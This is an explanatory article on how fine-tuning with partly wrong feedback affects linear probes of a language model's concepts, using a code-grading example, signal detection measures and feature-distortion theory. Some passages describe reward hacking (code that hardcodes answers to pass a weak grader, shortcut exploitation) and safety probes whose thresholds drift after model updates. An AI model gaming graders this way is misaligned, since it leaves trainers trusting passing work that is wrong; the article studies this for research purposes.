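# Does fine-tuning on imperfect feedback sharpen or distort a model's internal concepts?

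## Probes, fine-tuning and feedback that is partly wrong

Large language models learn in two stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune the same network on a much smaller amount of feedback about how it should behave, such as example answers to copy or scores for its own answers. Some of that feedback is usually wrong, because human raters misjudge answers they find hard to follow and automatic checks miss errors.

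Imperfect feedback means labels or rewards that differ, on some inputs, from the property the trainers want the model to track (the intended concept). Training on such feedback can change a model's answers, but its effect inside the network is less obvious. The intended concept might become easier or harder to recover from the network's activations. It might also stay just as recoverable but be represented differently, so that a detector built before the training no longer identifies it correctly.

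### A grader with too few tests

One exercise in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, is to sum the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting positions from zero. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) includes a wrong solution, written by a language model, that steps through the odd positions instead.

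Suppose an automatic grader runs only two tests, the empty list (expected answer 0) and the list [7, 7] (expected answer 7). The wrong program passes both. The list [1, 2, 3] would have exposed the error, since the right answer is 4 and the program returns 0. The grader therefore rewards "this code passes these tests" rather than the concept the trainers intended, "this code is correct".

Real graders also pass wrong code. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) retested 11,041 code changes that AI coding systems had written for SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. All had passed the benchmark's own tests, but stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). In one case, a function had to convert passwords to text, but 25 changes that left out the conversion passed because the original test used only passwords that were already text. The stronger tests are largely machine-written,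 so the exact share depends on their quality. Tests can also fail correct code. According to *CodeContests-O* (2026), the tests in CodeContests, a large collection of competition problems, accept only 85.18% of known correct programs and reject 81.52% of wrong ones. To keep the example simple, the imaginary grader errs only by passing wrong code.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) uses a fairly small model with 36 layers, each of which computes 2,560 numbers per token. To read information from the activations, researchers have to choose which layer and tokens to use. They often use the last token, because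 its activations can draw on all the text before it, or average over the whole response.

We can treat one such list, written h, as a point in a space with 2,560 dimensions. A concept corresponds to a direction in that space if inputs that fit the concept lie further along that direction than inputs that don't. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an image of the Matterhorn, whose activations would lie far along the directions for "peak" and "pyramid", and perhaps along one for "Matterhorn".

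The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to the strong version, on which every feature is a direction. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a spiral. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but is hard to refute. Probe results also depend on how the experimenter defines the feature. In a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, probes for "white piece or black piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece or your piece" reached 99%. So a poor result can mean that the experimenter looked for the wrong concept, not that the network fails to represent the board.

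### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations as its input. It computes

score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds them up, which measures how far h lies along the direction w. To fit the probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model and records h for each. Logistic regression then converts the score to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The model itself does not change. A cruder method sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, that difference keeps every property that systematically separates the two groups, relevant or not.

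Di Cicco used this procedure to test whether a model's activations at the end of a programming problem, before it has written any code, predict whether its first attempt will pass the tests. The model solved about 40% of the 444 problems at the first try. Di Cicco fitted probes on 80% of the problems, scored them on the rest, and repeated this over 50 random splits. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.881, while the length of the problem text alone gave 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the part of the activations that length could linearly explain, the probes still scored 0.842, so they relied on more than length, at least in this one model.

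It is less clear what the probe was detecting, because its label was "passed the tests". *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses the same label for its probe of code correctness, and Ribeiro and colleagues also treat test suites as a proxy. This is reasonable when the tests are thorough, but it would be a mistake with the two-test grader, because a probe fitted to the grader's verdicts learns the concept the grader measures. Studying the intended concept requires trusted labels, meaning labels known to match it. For code, these might come from a much larger test suite or careful expert review.

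### AUROC and the threshold

Di Cicco's result uses AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUC), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three correct programs score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and two wrong ones score 0.9 and −0.5. The correct program scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong program, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

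The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. A monitor that has to raise an alarm also needs a threshold, the score above which the probe reports that the property is present. The choice of threshold depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with misses. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which uses probes to look for false statements by AI systems, sets the threshold so that 1% of honest cases trigger a false alarm. Unlike the AUROC, the results at a fixed threshold depend on the scores' actual values. If all five scores above rise by 10, a threshold of 1 now puts every program in the "correct" group. Fine-tuning can shift scores in this way, which is one reason why a frozen probe, fitted before training and left unchanged, can give different results from a refitted one.

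### What fine-tuning changes

In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair prompts with the responses they want and train the model to make those responses more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the objective is the same next-token prediction as in pretraining, but applied only to the response, so the model learns to produce responses rather than user questions. If the model is being trained to judge code, the response can be a single word, "correct" or "incorrect".

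Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its computations. Many experiments use a cheaper method, low-rank adapters, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Each original weight matrix W₀ stays fixed, and training learns only a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so together they hold far fewer numbers than W₀. Their shared dimension, called the rank, is often 8 or 16. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues could cut the number of trainable values by a factor of 10,000 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

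Adapters often perform as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found no difference in performance on small and medium-sized datasets, and none in reinforcement learning even with rank-1 adapters. But Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure. A finding about how adapters affect a concept may therefore not carry over to full fine-tuning, and needs to be tested there.

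In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, so it needs no examples. A reward function scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The reward may come from a second model that has learned to predict human preferences, or from a program that checks the answer. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training on test results as a standard method for code models, usually with a reward only when the code passes every test.

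*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such method. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 programs pass the two-test grader and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The passing programs each have an advantage of about 1.7, and the failing ones about −0.6. If one of the passing programs steps through the wrong positions, its advantage is also about 1.7, so the update does not distinguish it from the three correct programs.

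### Four ways for feedback to be wrong

Suppose a fault in the grading software flips one verdict in twenty at random, regardless of the program being graded. No feature of the code predicts which verdicts will flip, so the model can match the flipped verdicts only by memorising individual cases. Some label errors remain even after careful filtering. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated that 0.74% of the labels in their own dataset were wrong, though that figure comes from a comparison with another AI model's judgements, and the errors may not be random.

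A weaker teacher makes a different kind of error, concentrated on the hard cases. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) popularized a setup in which a small model labels examples and a larger model trains on them, as a stand-in for humans supervising systems more capable than themselves. A small model that marks code, for example, might catch a crash but miss an indexing error in a long function. According to the theory in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student can outperform its teacher, but too much training on the teacher's labels makes it overfit to the teacher's errors.

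Labels can also follow a shortcut, a feature that usually agrees with the intended concept in the training data but is distinct from it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately created such labels in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and the faulty labels depended only on whether the second sentence contained a negation word such as "not" or "never". Feedback on code can follow shortcuts too. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that all the AI judges it examined were easily swayed by surface features and tended to favour programs with longer variable names or with comments asserting that the code was right. If a model were trained on such judgements, long variable names would predict part of its feedback.

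Finally, a model may earn a reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The model's own behaviour helps to create the error, because training searches for whatever scores well. A program that returns 7 for the list [7, 7] and 0 for everything else would get full marks from the two-test grader. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, attribute reward hacking, and the weaker models that result, to tests that cover too little. When they trained a model with a more varied set of tests aimed at nearly correct programs, its score on a separate coding benchmark rose from 65.4 to 67.8. This is evidence about the model's behaviour and doesn't show what happened to its activations.

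These categories overlap. A weaker teacher may make mistakes because it relies on a shortcut, and a model can exploit that shortcut to earn reward.

### Why the answer is not obvious

Training changes the weights so that the model's activations become more useful for predicting the feedback, or for producing responses that score well. In the running example, the correctness of the code predicts the grader's verdict very well. If the model already has some representation of correctness from pretraining, fine-tuning might strengthen it and make the concept easier to read from the activations, despite the bad labels.

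But the program that uses the wrong positions gets the same verdict as the correct one, so the model gains nothing by telling them apart. An update that gives both the same answer may make the model's activations for them more similar, which would blur the difference the trainers care about. The update could instead keep the activations distinct and change only the readout, which is how the model turns what its activations represent into an answer.

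Ordinary measurements can easily miss the difference between "passes these tests" and "is correct". Suppose 50 of 100 programs pass the tests and 10 of those 50 are wrong, roughly the share that Yu and colleagues found. The 50 programs that fail are all wrong too. A probe that detects only "passes these tests" would still have an AUROC of about 0.92 for "is correct", counting ties as half. Among the 50 programs that pass, which include every case where the two concepts differ, the same probe would do no better than chance.

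The people with most at stake here are researchers who hope to read the truth from a model whose answers they cannot check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, set out the worry: a model that learns from human ratings may produce errors that the raters can't detect. Activations could offer a way around this. On ten sets of questions, five language models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time on average, after a correction for bias towards particular answers. Linear probes with access to correct labels reached 83.7%. (Some of that gap may reflect the probes learning the particular task and not anything the model represents as truth.)

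The hardest questions lack correct labels. Mallen and colleagues study whether a probe can be fitted on questions easy enough for people to check, then applied to questions that are too hard to check. They note that even a probe no more accurate than the model's own answers could help if it makes different mistakes. This approach assumes that the truth can still be read from the model's activations after fine-tuning. Where people can't check a model's answers, they also can't reliably grade them during training, so the models for which such a probe would be most useful are the ones most likely to have learned from imperfect feedback.

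## Four different things that sharpen or distort can mean

Suppose a team fits a probe for "this code is correct" using trusted labels, and the probe classifies 84% of test programs correctly. The team then fine-tunes the model on the two-test grader's verdicts, runs the same probe again and gets 58%. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the training damaged the model's representation of correctness or left it intact and raised every program's probe score by the same amount.

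### Four measurements

The team can learn much more by taking four measurements before and after fine-tuning, with the same programs, prompts, layer and tokens each time.

The *refitted AUROC* shows whether the concept is still recoverable after fine-tuning. The team trains a new probe on the fine-tuned model's activations for some of the programs, then tests it on the rest. If the new probe does better than the original probe did on the original model, the concept has become easier to read, which is what sharpening means. If it does worse, a linear rule recovers less of the concept than before.

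The *frozen AUROC* comes from the original probe, applied unchanged to the new activations. If it falls while the refitted AUROC stays steady, the concept is still there but its direction has moved. For example, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that refitted probes recovered most of the performance that frozen ones had lost.

The *frozen accuracy* is the accuracy of the original probe at its old threshold. If it falls while the frozen AUROC holds steady, the programs are still in roughly the same order, but their scores have shifted relative to the threshold. Both this shift and a change of direction count as drift.

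The last measurement is how well the *model's own answers* follow the concept, and it needs no probe. The team asks the model whether each program is correct and compares the answers with the trusted labels. A one-word answer doesn't show how close the decision was, so Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, scores each item by the difference between the log probabilities of the two possible answers. These scores give an AUROC. If this AUROC falls while the refitted AUROC holds steady, the readout has changed.

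### An example in two dimensions

A two-dimensional example can show how the measurements can disagree, although real activations have thousands of dimensions. Suppose the activations for correct programs are normally distributed around (1, 0) and those for wrong programs around (−1, 0), both with a variance of 1 in every direction. There are equally many correct and wrong programs. The probe classifies a program as correct when the first coordinate of its activation is above 0.

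A correct program scores above 0 with probability Φ(1), or 84%, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Wrong programs score below 0 equally often, so the accuracy is 84%. The AUROC is the probability that a random correct program scores higher than a random wrong one. The difference between their scores has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92.

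Fine-tuning could then move the clouds in several ways:

| Change | Refitted AUROC | Frozen AUROC | Frozen accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 | 84% |
| Means move out to ±1.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 93% |
| Means rotate by 60° | 0.92 | 0.76 | 69% |
| Both means shift by +2 along the first axis | 0.92 | 0.92 | 58% |
| Means shrink to ±0.2 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 58% |

After the rotation, the centres are still 2 apart, but only half of that distance lies along the frozen probe's axis. A rotation by an angle θ leaves a separation of 2 cos θ along that axis. At 90° the frozen probe does no better than chance, and beyond that it ranks wrong programs above correct ones, although a refitted probe would still reach 0.92.

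The last two rows have the same accuracy for different reasons. After the shift, the clouds are centred on 3 and 1, so nearly every correct program passes the threshold, but so do 84% of the wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 2 restores the original accuracy. After the shrinkage, the clouds almost coincide, and no threshold or direction will separate them.

The table treats all programs alike, which could hide a further kind of distortion. Suppose fine-tuning rotates the means by 120° for short programs, which resemble the training data, but leaves the means for long programs unchanged. Separate probes for short and long programs would each reach 0.92. A single probe for both would have to point halfway between the two directions, and would reach only 0.76. The features have changed unevenly, so one linear rule no longer fits both kinds of input. To detect this, the team has to test probes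 on inputs both like and unlike the training data.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, has separate terms for the problems in the last two rows. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) applies it to airport security officers. An officer's hit rate is the share of bags containing a prohibited item that the officer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags the officer flags. An officer who becomes more suspicious will raise both rates without getting better at telling the two kinds of bag apart.

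The theory therefore measures the ability to tell the two kinds of bag apart (sensitivity, written d′) separately from the readiness to say yes (the criterion, c):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z is the inverse of Φ, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If both kinds of bag produce normally distributed evidence with the same spread, d′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and c is how far the threshold is from their midpoint. A negative c means a tendency to say yes.

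We can treat the frozen probe as the officer and correct programs as its targets. The probe starts with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a criterion (c) of 0. After the shift, its hit rate is 99.9% and its false-alarm rate is 84%, so c falls to −2 while d′ stays at 2. After the shrinkage instead, the rates are 58% and 42%, so d′ falls to 0.4 and c stays at 0.

Frozen probes on real models can have the same problem as in the shift. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fitted probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and applied the probes unchanged to updated versions of the same models. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18. One update had the opposite effect, reducing the share of harmful prompts that the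 probe caught from 73.8% to 36.5%. These were ordinary public releases, so scores can evidently change a lot without a deliberately faulty training signal. Shire and Kim needed changes in both the mean and the spread of the scores to account for the new false-alarm rates, so the change was not a pure shift.

Unequal spreads also make d′ less reliable when it is calculated at a single threshold. When Sterchi and colleagues told 31 officers to flag bags more readily, d′ fell, although nothing suggests the officers had become worse at screening. One likely reason is that prohibited items vary in how hard they are to spot, which spreads out the evidence for them. Wrong programs also vary, from obvious crashes to subtle indexing errors, so a team that calculates d′ at one threshold might mistake a shift in threshold for a loss of sensitivity. Laubrock avoids this dependence by calculating d′ from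 the AUROC as √2 × z(AUROC), which gives a d′ of about 2 for an AUROC of 0.92.

### When the answers don't follow the concept

Laubrock compared probes with models' own answers in six families of open models, before and after post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant). One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Refitted probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly or almost perfectly in every model. But the answers of one pretrained model, Apertus 1.5 8B, had a d′ of −0.88 (equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.27). After supervised fine-tuning, its answers separated the statements as well as the probe did. The training had repaired the readout, while the refitted probe had no room to improve.

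A negative d′ means the model gave false statements more support than true ones. The pretrained model answered "False" to almost everything, but that bias can't explain a negative d′ because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Laubrock found a possible reason by fitting a probe on simple statements without negation and applying it to the negated ones. The probe also put the negated statements in the wrong order (d′ = −1.43), as if it detected whether the city and country belonged together regardless of the "not". Laubrock did not test whether the model's answers followed the probe's direction on individual statements.

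The two-dimensional example can produce the same mismatch. If the model bases its answers on the second coordinate, they will be no better than chance, even though all three probe measurements are unchanged. If it uses the first coordinate with the sign reversed, its answers will have an AUROC of 0.08.

The result also depends on which tokens are examined. In another task, the models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Laubrock fitted probes on one version of each model and tested them on the other, after rescaling the activations so that only a change of direction would matter. At the tokens of the text, the average loss in d′ relative to refitted probes was at most 0.15. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average loss was between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Refitted probes at that last token also did worse after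 post-training on at least one set of texts in four of the six families, so some models had lost linearly readable information there.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A refitted probe needs training, so its success might come from its own learning rather than from anything the model represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check this, using probes trained to identify parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each distinct word gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can do well only by memorising which tag goes with which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real part-of-speech tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

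A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The more flexible probe was only 0.1 points better on the real tags but far better at memorising the random ones. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, though their 71.2% on the random tags suggests that they can memorise too.

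Control tasks matter even more when comparing two sets of activations. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Fine-tuning could create a similar difference, and the refitted AUROC would then rise without the concept becoming sharper. The remedy is to run the control task at every stage, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) does for 19 checkpoints from the pretraining of two models.

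Critics of control tasks doubt that random tags are a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, while a control task gives it one fixed tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table, unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule then gets a worse score, even if its final accuracy is high.

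Whole programs rarely repeat the way words do, so a simpler control is to shuffle the labels and refit the probe. When Laubrock did this for the authorship task, the average AUROC dropped to 0.50, which rules out memorisation as an explanation. But classifiers that only counted words did at least as well as the probes, so much of the information was on the surface of the text, and the shuffling result doesn't show that the model computed anything beyond that.

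### Decodable but not used

A model can also carry information that plays no part in its output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing information from BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They fitted a linear classifier for some grammatical property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear classifier could beat guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

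Linear probes were 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing. Deleting this information from BERT barely changed its word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. By contrast, deleting information about broad parts of speech, which probes decoded with 92% accuracy, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deletion reduced word-prediction accuracy, although six is a small number for judging a correlation.

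This method can damage the model simply by deleting too many directions. Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 directions to erase the grammatical relations between words, and deleting that many at random was enough to lower word-prediction accuracy to 12%. The findings also depend on the task. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, deleting the information about where phrases begin and end lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, so the model did make some use of it.

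The same gap appears in more recent language models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that encode which broader category a concept belongs to. Linear methods could recover the relation in all four models, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions had only a weak influence on the words it predicted. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both this gap and its reverse in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects affected the model's count even though probes could barely decode the count from them. In the final layers, probes decoded it accurately from the same positions, but those activations no longer affected the answer.

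A probe refitted after fine-tuning can therefore have the same AUROC as before even if the model has stopped using the concept. Comparing the AUROC with the model's answers helps, but the answers can track the concept through a correlated feature. To show that the model uses a particular direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and compare the effect on the answers with the effect of changing them along random directions.

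### The prompt is part of the measurement

A probe built from a difference of averages also depends on how the researcher words the prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, then used each of the 36 pairings with the same tasks. Two directions built from the same wordings but different tasks were nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle). Across different wordings, the cosine was 0.37, an angle of about 68°.

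That is a bigger turn than the 60° rotation in the two-dimensional example, and no training was involved. In one family of four models, rewording only the "ordinary use" prompts also reversed the correlation between probe score and model size, from +0.94 to −0.82. Noël presents this as a fault in the measuring method and makes no claim about whether models represent being tested.

A team that words its prompts differently before and after fine-tuning therefore can't attribute a change of direction to the training. It needs to use the same prompts both times and repeat the comparison with several wordings. Prompt wording also affects measurements of the model's answers. When Laubrock moved the authorship question from after the text to before it, the estimated effect of post-training on d′ changed by 0.30 on average, while the effect averaged 0.43 in size.

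### A wrong belief is a separate matter

All four measurements compare the model with the trusted labels, so they can also pick up ordinary mistakes about the world. Suppose fine-tuning leads the model to interpret the exercise about odd numbers at even positions as counting from one instead of zero. Under that interpretation, the wrong program, which steps through the odd positions, does what the exercise requires, so both the model and a probe for correctness will classify it as correct. This is an error according to the trusted labels, but the representation of correctness may still be working well, because the change is in the model's understanding of the exercise.

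A false belief should affect the model's other answers as well as its verdicts. Asked for the right output for the list [1, 2, 3], this model would probably give 0, the wrong program's output. A model that had only learned to approve whatever the grader approves might still give the right answer, 4. The probe's errors should also cluster on programs where the counting rule matters, so the team would have to examine individual mistakes as well as the overall AUROC.

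Laubrock added correctly labelled examples to the prompt to test whether the models judged authorship poorly because they had a mistaken idea of what AI writing looks like. With 16 examples, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on short chat messages and in 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. But in all five direct comparisons, the post-trained model still did worse than its pretrained version. Mistaken beliefs of this kind can explain part of the models' poor performance, but not the additional loss after post-training.

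## How fine-tuning distorts features even when the labels are right

Even when every label is correct, fine-tuning can change the features of inputs that resemble the training data and leave the features of other inputs almost untouched. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) worked out the mechanism in a very simple network and then tested it on image classifiers. Their theory is a useful baseline because a researcher can't blame wrong labels for damage that correct labels would also have done.

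### Why some features change and others don't

The network computes its output in two steps:

f(x) = vᵀBx

The input x is a list of d numbers. The matrix B turns it into k features, where k is less than d, and the head v takes a weighted sum of those features to give a single output. In a language model, B would correspond to the layers that produce the activations and v to the output layer. B starts at its pretrained value, B₀. The head is new, so it starts at zero or at random values.

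Fine-tuning updates v and B together. The alternative is to keep B₀ fixed and train only the head, v. Kumar and colleagues call this linear probing because it fits the head in the same way as a linear probe. Here, though, the head produces the model's answers, so we call it head-only training to avoid confusion with probes that only read a concept.

Both methods try to reduce the squared error on the training examples. For an input x with label y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

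2 (vᵀBx − y) v xᵀ

Each training step sums these gradients over the examples and subtracts a small multiple of the total from B. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0, so multiplying the gradient by u gives zero and the step doesn't change Bu. The features of an input in direction u therefore stay the same throughout training, while the features of the training inputs keep changing until the errors are gone.

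But all inputs share one head, and by the end of training that head fits the altered features of the training inputs. The features of an input in direction u still have their pretrained form, so the model gives the wrong answer when it applies the head to them. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change "feature distortion."

### An example with one training input

Suppose inputs have two coordinates and there is only one feature, so B = (b₁, b₂) and v is a single number. The true rule is y = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Pretraining has produced the perfect feature, B₀ = (0.6, 0.8), so the right head is v = 1. Fine-tuning starts with v = 0 and trains on one input, (1, 0), with the correct label, 0.6.

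Training only the head means solving 0.6v = 0.6, so v = 1. The overall weights vB are then (0.6, 0.8), which give the right output for every input.

Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together, but b₂ can't change because the second coordinate of the training input is 0. Each tiny step changes v in proportion to b₁ and b₁ in proportion to v, with the same constant, so v² and b₁² grow at the same rate and v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of −0.36. Training stops when the output matches the label, which happens when vb₁ = 0.6. Solving the two equations gives v ≈ 0.67 and b₁ ≈ 0.90, so the overall weights are about (0.60, 0.53).

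The fine-tuned model gives the correct output for (1, 0), but for (0, 1) it gives 0.53 instead of 0.8. Fine-tuning reached the label partly by making the feature larger, so the head weight v stopped at 0.67. The output for the unseen direction is correct only if v is 1. Stopping earlier wouldn't have helped, because v rises steadily from 0 and is closest to 1 at the end.

Refitting the probe can't fully repair this either, even with trusted labels for both inputs. The probe would need a weight of 0.67 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), and no single linear rule on this feature fits both.

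### The general result and its assumptions

Kumar and colleagues prove that something similar happens in larger linear networks. They assume that:

- the network has two linear layers, and training minimises squared error in very small steps;
- the pretrained features are good, meaning that B₀ is close (apart from a rotation) to a matrix B⋆ that works for both the training inputs and the shifted ones;
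- the shift is large, so that the training inputs leave many directions uncovered and the test inputs vary in those directions too;
- the labels are correct, with y = v⋆ᵀB⋆x exactly.

The lower bound on fine-tuning's error doesn't need the last assumption, but the comparison with head-only training does. The bound is

√L ≥ √σ × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ]

L is the mean squared error on shifted inputs, and σ measures how much those inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data. w⋆ is the vector of true overall weights, φ measures how far the initial head is from the right one, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. The bound holds throughout training.

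The proof uses the same link between v and B as the example to show that a model whose head starts far from v⋆ will get some inputs wrong. The features never change in the uncovered directions, so the model can be right there only if the head moves close to v⋆. But moving the head that far also changes the features of the training inputs a lot, which makes the model wrong on those inputs.

The two-dimensional example has too few dimensions to meet the theorem's conditions, but we can still put its numbers into the formula. If the shifted inputs have a variance of 1 in both directions, the formula gives a minimum of 0.2 for √L, and the actual value is 0.27.

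### The same example with a wrong label

Kumar and colleagues don't study wrong labels, so this illustration goes beyond their paper. Suppose the label for (1, 0) is 0.9 instead of 0.6 and everything else stays the same.

| Label for (1, 0) | Training | Head v | Features B | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (correct) | Head only | 1.00 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
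| 0.6 (correct) | Fine-tuning | 0.67 | (0.90, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 (wrong) | Head only | 1.50 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 (wrong) | Fine-tuning | 0.86 | (1.05, 0.80) | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Fine-tuning on the wrong label distorts the features more than fine-tuning on the correct one. The cosine between the learned features and the true direction is 0.96 with the wrong label and 0.98 with the correct one, a turn of about 16° instead of 11°. But the fine-tuned model's output for (0, 1) is 0.69, much closer to the true value of 0.8 than the 1.2 that head-only training gives. When the features are frozen, a label that is 50% too high makes every output 50% too high.

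So the model with the worse features gives the better answer on the unseen input. The model with frozen features still represents the concept perfectly, and a probe refitted on trusted labels would recover it completely.

The direction of the error also matters. If the wrong label is 0.3, fine-tuning ends at about (0.30, 0.33) and the cosine is 0.996, so the features are less distorted than with the correct label. In this example, distortion depends on how far training has to move the output from its starting value of 0, whether or not the label is right. So we can't conclude that wrong labels always do more damage. Some experiments find that training on a weaker model's labels makes the right concept easier to read.

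*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) derives a related formula for language models. It treats the network as responding linearly to small changes in its weights. After one training step, the features of an input x have changed by

η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, V₀ is the initial head and δᵢ is the model's error on training example i, measured against that example's label. Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly an update that changes the features of xᵢ also changes those of x. In the linear network, Θ is zero whenever the two inputs are at right angles. This may not hold in a real language model, so we should expect the features of unfamiliar inputs to change somewhat too. Wrong labels affect the features through δᵢ. If the model already assigns high probability to the right answer, a wrong label makes δᵢ large, which produces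 a large update to the features.

### Tests on ten shifts in image data

Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on image classifiers with good pretrained features. They trained on one kind of image and tested on another. For example, one model learned from sketches and had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings. Another learned to recognise land use in satellite images of North America and had to do the same for Africa and Europe. The average accuracies over six training datasets and ten shifted test sets were:

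| Training | Images like the training data | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning was about 2 points better than head-only training on familiar images and 7 points worse on shifted ones. The 7-point gap is an average over ten test sets. Fine-tuning was 18 to 24 points worse on three of them, 2.5 to 6 points worse on five, and better on two.

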